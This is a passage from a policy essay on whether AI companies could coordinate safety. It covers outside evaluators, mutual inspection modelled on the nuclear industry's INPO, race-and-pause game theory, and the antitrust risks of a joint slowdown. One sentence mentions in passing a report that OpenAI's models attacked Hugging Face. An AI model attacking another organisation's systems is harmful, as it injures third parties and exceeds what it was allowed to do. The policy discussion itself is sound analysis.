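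The practices that spread this way may be the ones that cost companies little. Within a day, OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, but admitting them need not delay a product. Holding back the hospital model for three months would cost much more, and a rival might prefer to sell its own version rather than delay too.

### What small numbers make easier

A government could supervise five companies very closely, since fifty evaluators would be enough to put ten in each. Amodei compares his proposed evaluators to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The United States has more than 4,000 banks, so fifty people could not cover them all this way.

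The companies could also watch one another. Five companies form only 10 pairs, while fifty form 1,225. Their engineers know where a rival might cut corners, and competition gives each company a motive to catch the others cheating, which Anthropic's trustees lack. However, a rival might complain about a safe model to delay it.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident threatened every company that owned a reactor, because a frightened public might turn against all of them. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other plants inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants and shows the chief executives how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades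 when it sets premiums.

The Price-Anderson Act gives reactor owners another reason to care about safety at each other's plants. If an accident costs more than the plant's insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country can be required to contribute, now more than $100 million per reactor. An engineer from Ohio who inspects a plant in Georgia is therefore protecting his employer's money. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

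Pressure from other companies didn't always work without a regulator. INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the plant's owner a damning assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer across the industry after INPO's founding, but the Commission also tightened its rules in those years, so it's hard to say how much INPO's inspections contributed.

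AI companies have less reason to protect one another than utilities did in the 1980s. Utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so they gained little when a distant plant closed, whereas Anthropic could win OpenAI's customers the same day. No accident at one AI company has yet threatened all of them in the same way. Two months after the news that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic released a new model, and two months after that it sold shares to the public. An engineer who inspected a rival's laboratory could also take valuable secrets back to their own company. AI companies don't need a licence to operate in the United States, so no American regulator can withdraw one.

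INPO began with several dozen utilities, so it didn't need a small membership. The shared threat and the regulator seem to have mattered more. Congress could create part of that threat for AI companies by making them share the cost of a disaster that one of them couldn't pay for. If an attack using OpenAI's model could cost Anthropic $1 billion, Anthropic would have a good reason to ask how OpenAI had tested the model.

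### Slowing down alone or together

*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be, and how sure the players are that the prize exists. In some conditions both pause, in others both race, and in others the leader pauses while the other races to catch up. The most hopeful case for an agreement is when both would prefer to pause but neither trusts the other to do it, because proof that the other had stopped would then be enough for each to pause.

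Anthropic has said it is in that position. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that in June the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would mostly change which company was in front. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months, and none did.

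In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computers at a certain rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer could release it or train it further. The companies might also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. But Musk's endorsement was three words long, and neither he nor Altman backed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Mark Zuckerberg didn't join them, and argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models because consumers won't buy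 a dangerous product. His argument works for consumers but not for the patients in the hospital example, because they don't buy the model.

Altman said the same day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment". Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* treats this partly as a dig at Anthropic, which was about to list. OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027, so Altman gave up little by ruling out 2026, and doing so could have embarrassed a rival.

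Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed that the company had delayed training a new model for more than a month, although thezvi concluded from the same prospectus that Anthropic would do little alone. On 30 November Amodei put the delay at six weeks or longer. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. A company can therefore slow down a little by itself, though six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company with Anthropic's money.

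Outsiders can't check even that much. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. A data centre training a new model looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside each company could tell the difference, so a joint pause would depend on giving them access and letting them report their findings to the other companies.

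### When a pause looks like a cartel

American competition law makes such an agreement risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to produce less. A promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models could look like an agreement to produce less.

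A good motive might not protect companies that agree to limit competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. Antitrust law is based on the premise that competition is good, and the Court would not let an industry argue that competition in its own market was too dangerous.

Felstead uses a scheme from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to explain how the legal risk depends on the design. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses, and the others stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and greatest if the companies make a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work.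 The commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause reliable are also what a plaintiff would use to prove a conspiracy.

Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google. They claim an agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, so a cautious company lawyer might advise against a pause that a court would eventually allow.

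In October, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a joint slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" and suspected that large companies wanted protection from smaller ones. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes a similar objection to Amodei's evaluators, since a rule Anthropic already follows would mostly burden its competitors.

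European carmakers worked together on technology to clean up exhaust fumes, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined the companies, including Volkswagen, about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. AI companies that met to discuss safeguards could also agree on weak ones, and an antitrust exemption would make it harder to punish them.

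Some safety work may not need an antitrust exemption. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. He also pointed to a 2014 policy on sharing information about cyber threats. Under a similar policy, OpenAI could warn Anthropic that criminals had bypassed a safeguard. The 2014 policy doesn't settle whether the two could agree on a release date. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring every developer to stop at a specified level of danger, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring.

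Without such a law, guardians could still act separately. The OpenAI Foundation could announce that OpenAI won't release anything like the hospital model until outside testers have approved its safeguards. Anthropic's trustees could then urge their directors to adopt the same rule, without any promise between the companies. The Justice Department acknowledges that Section 1 often can't be used against rivals who merely observe and respond to each other. But either company could drop its rule as soon as it suspected the other of preparing a launch.
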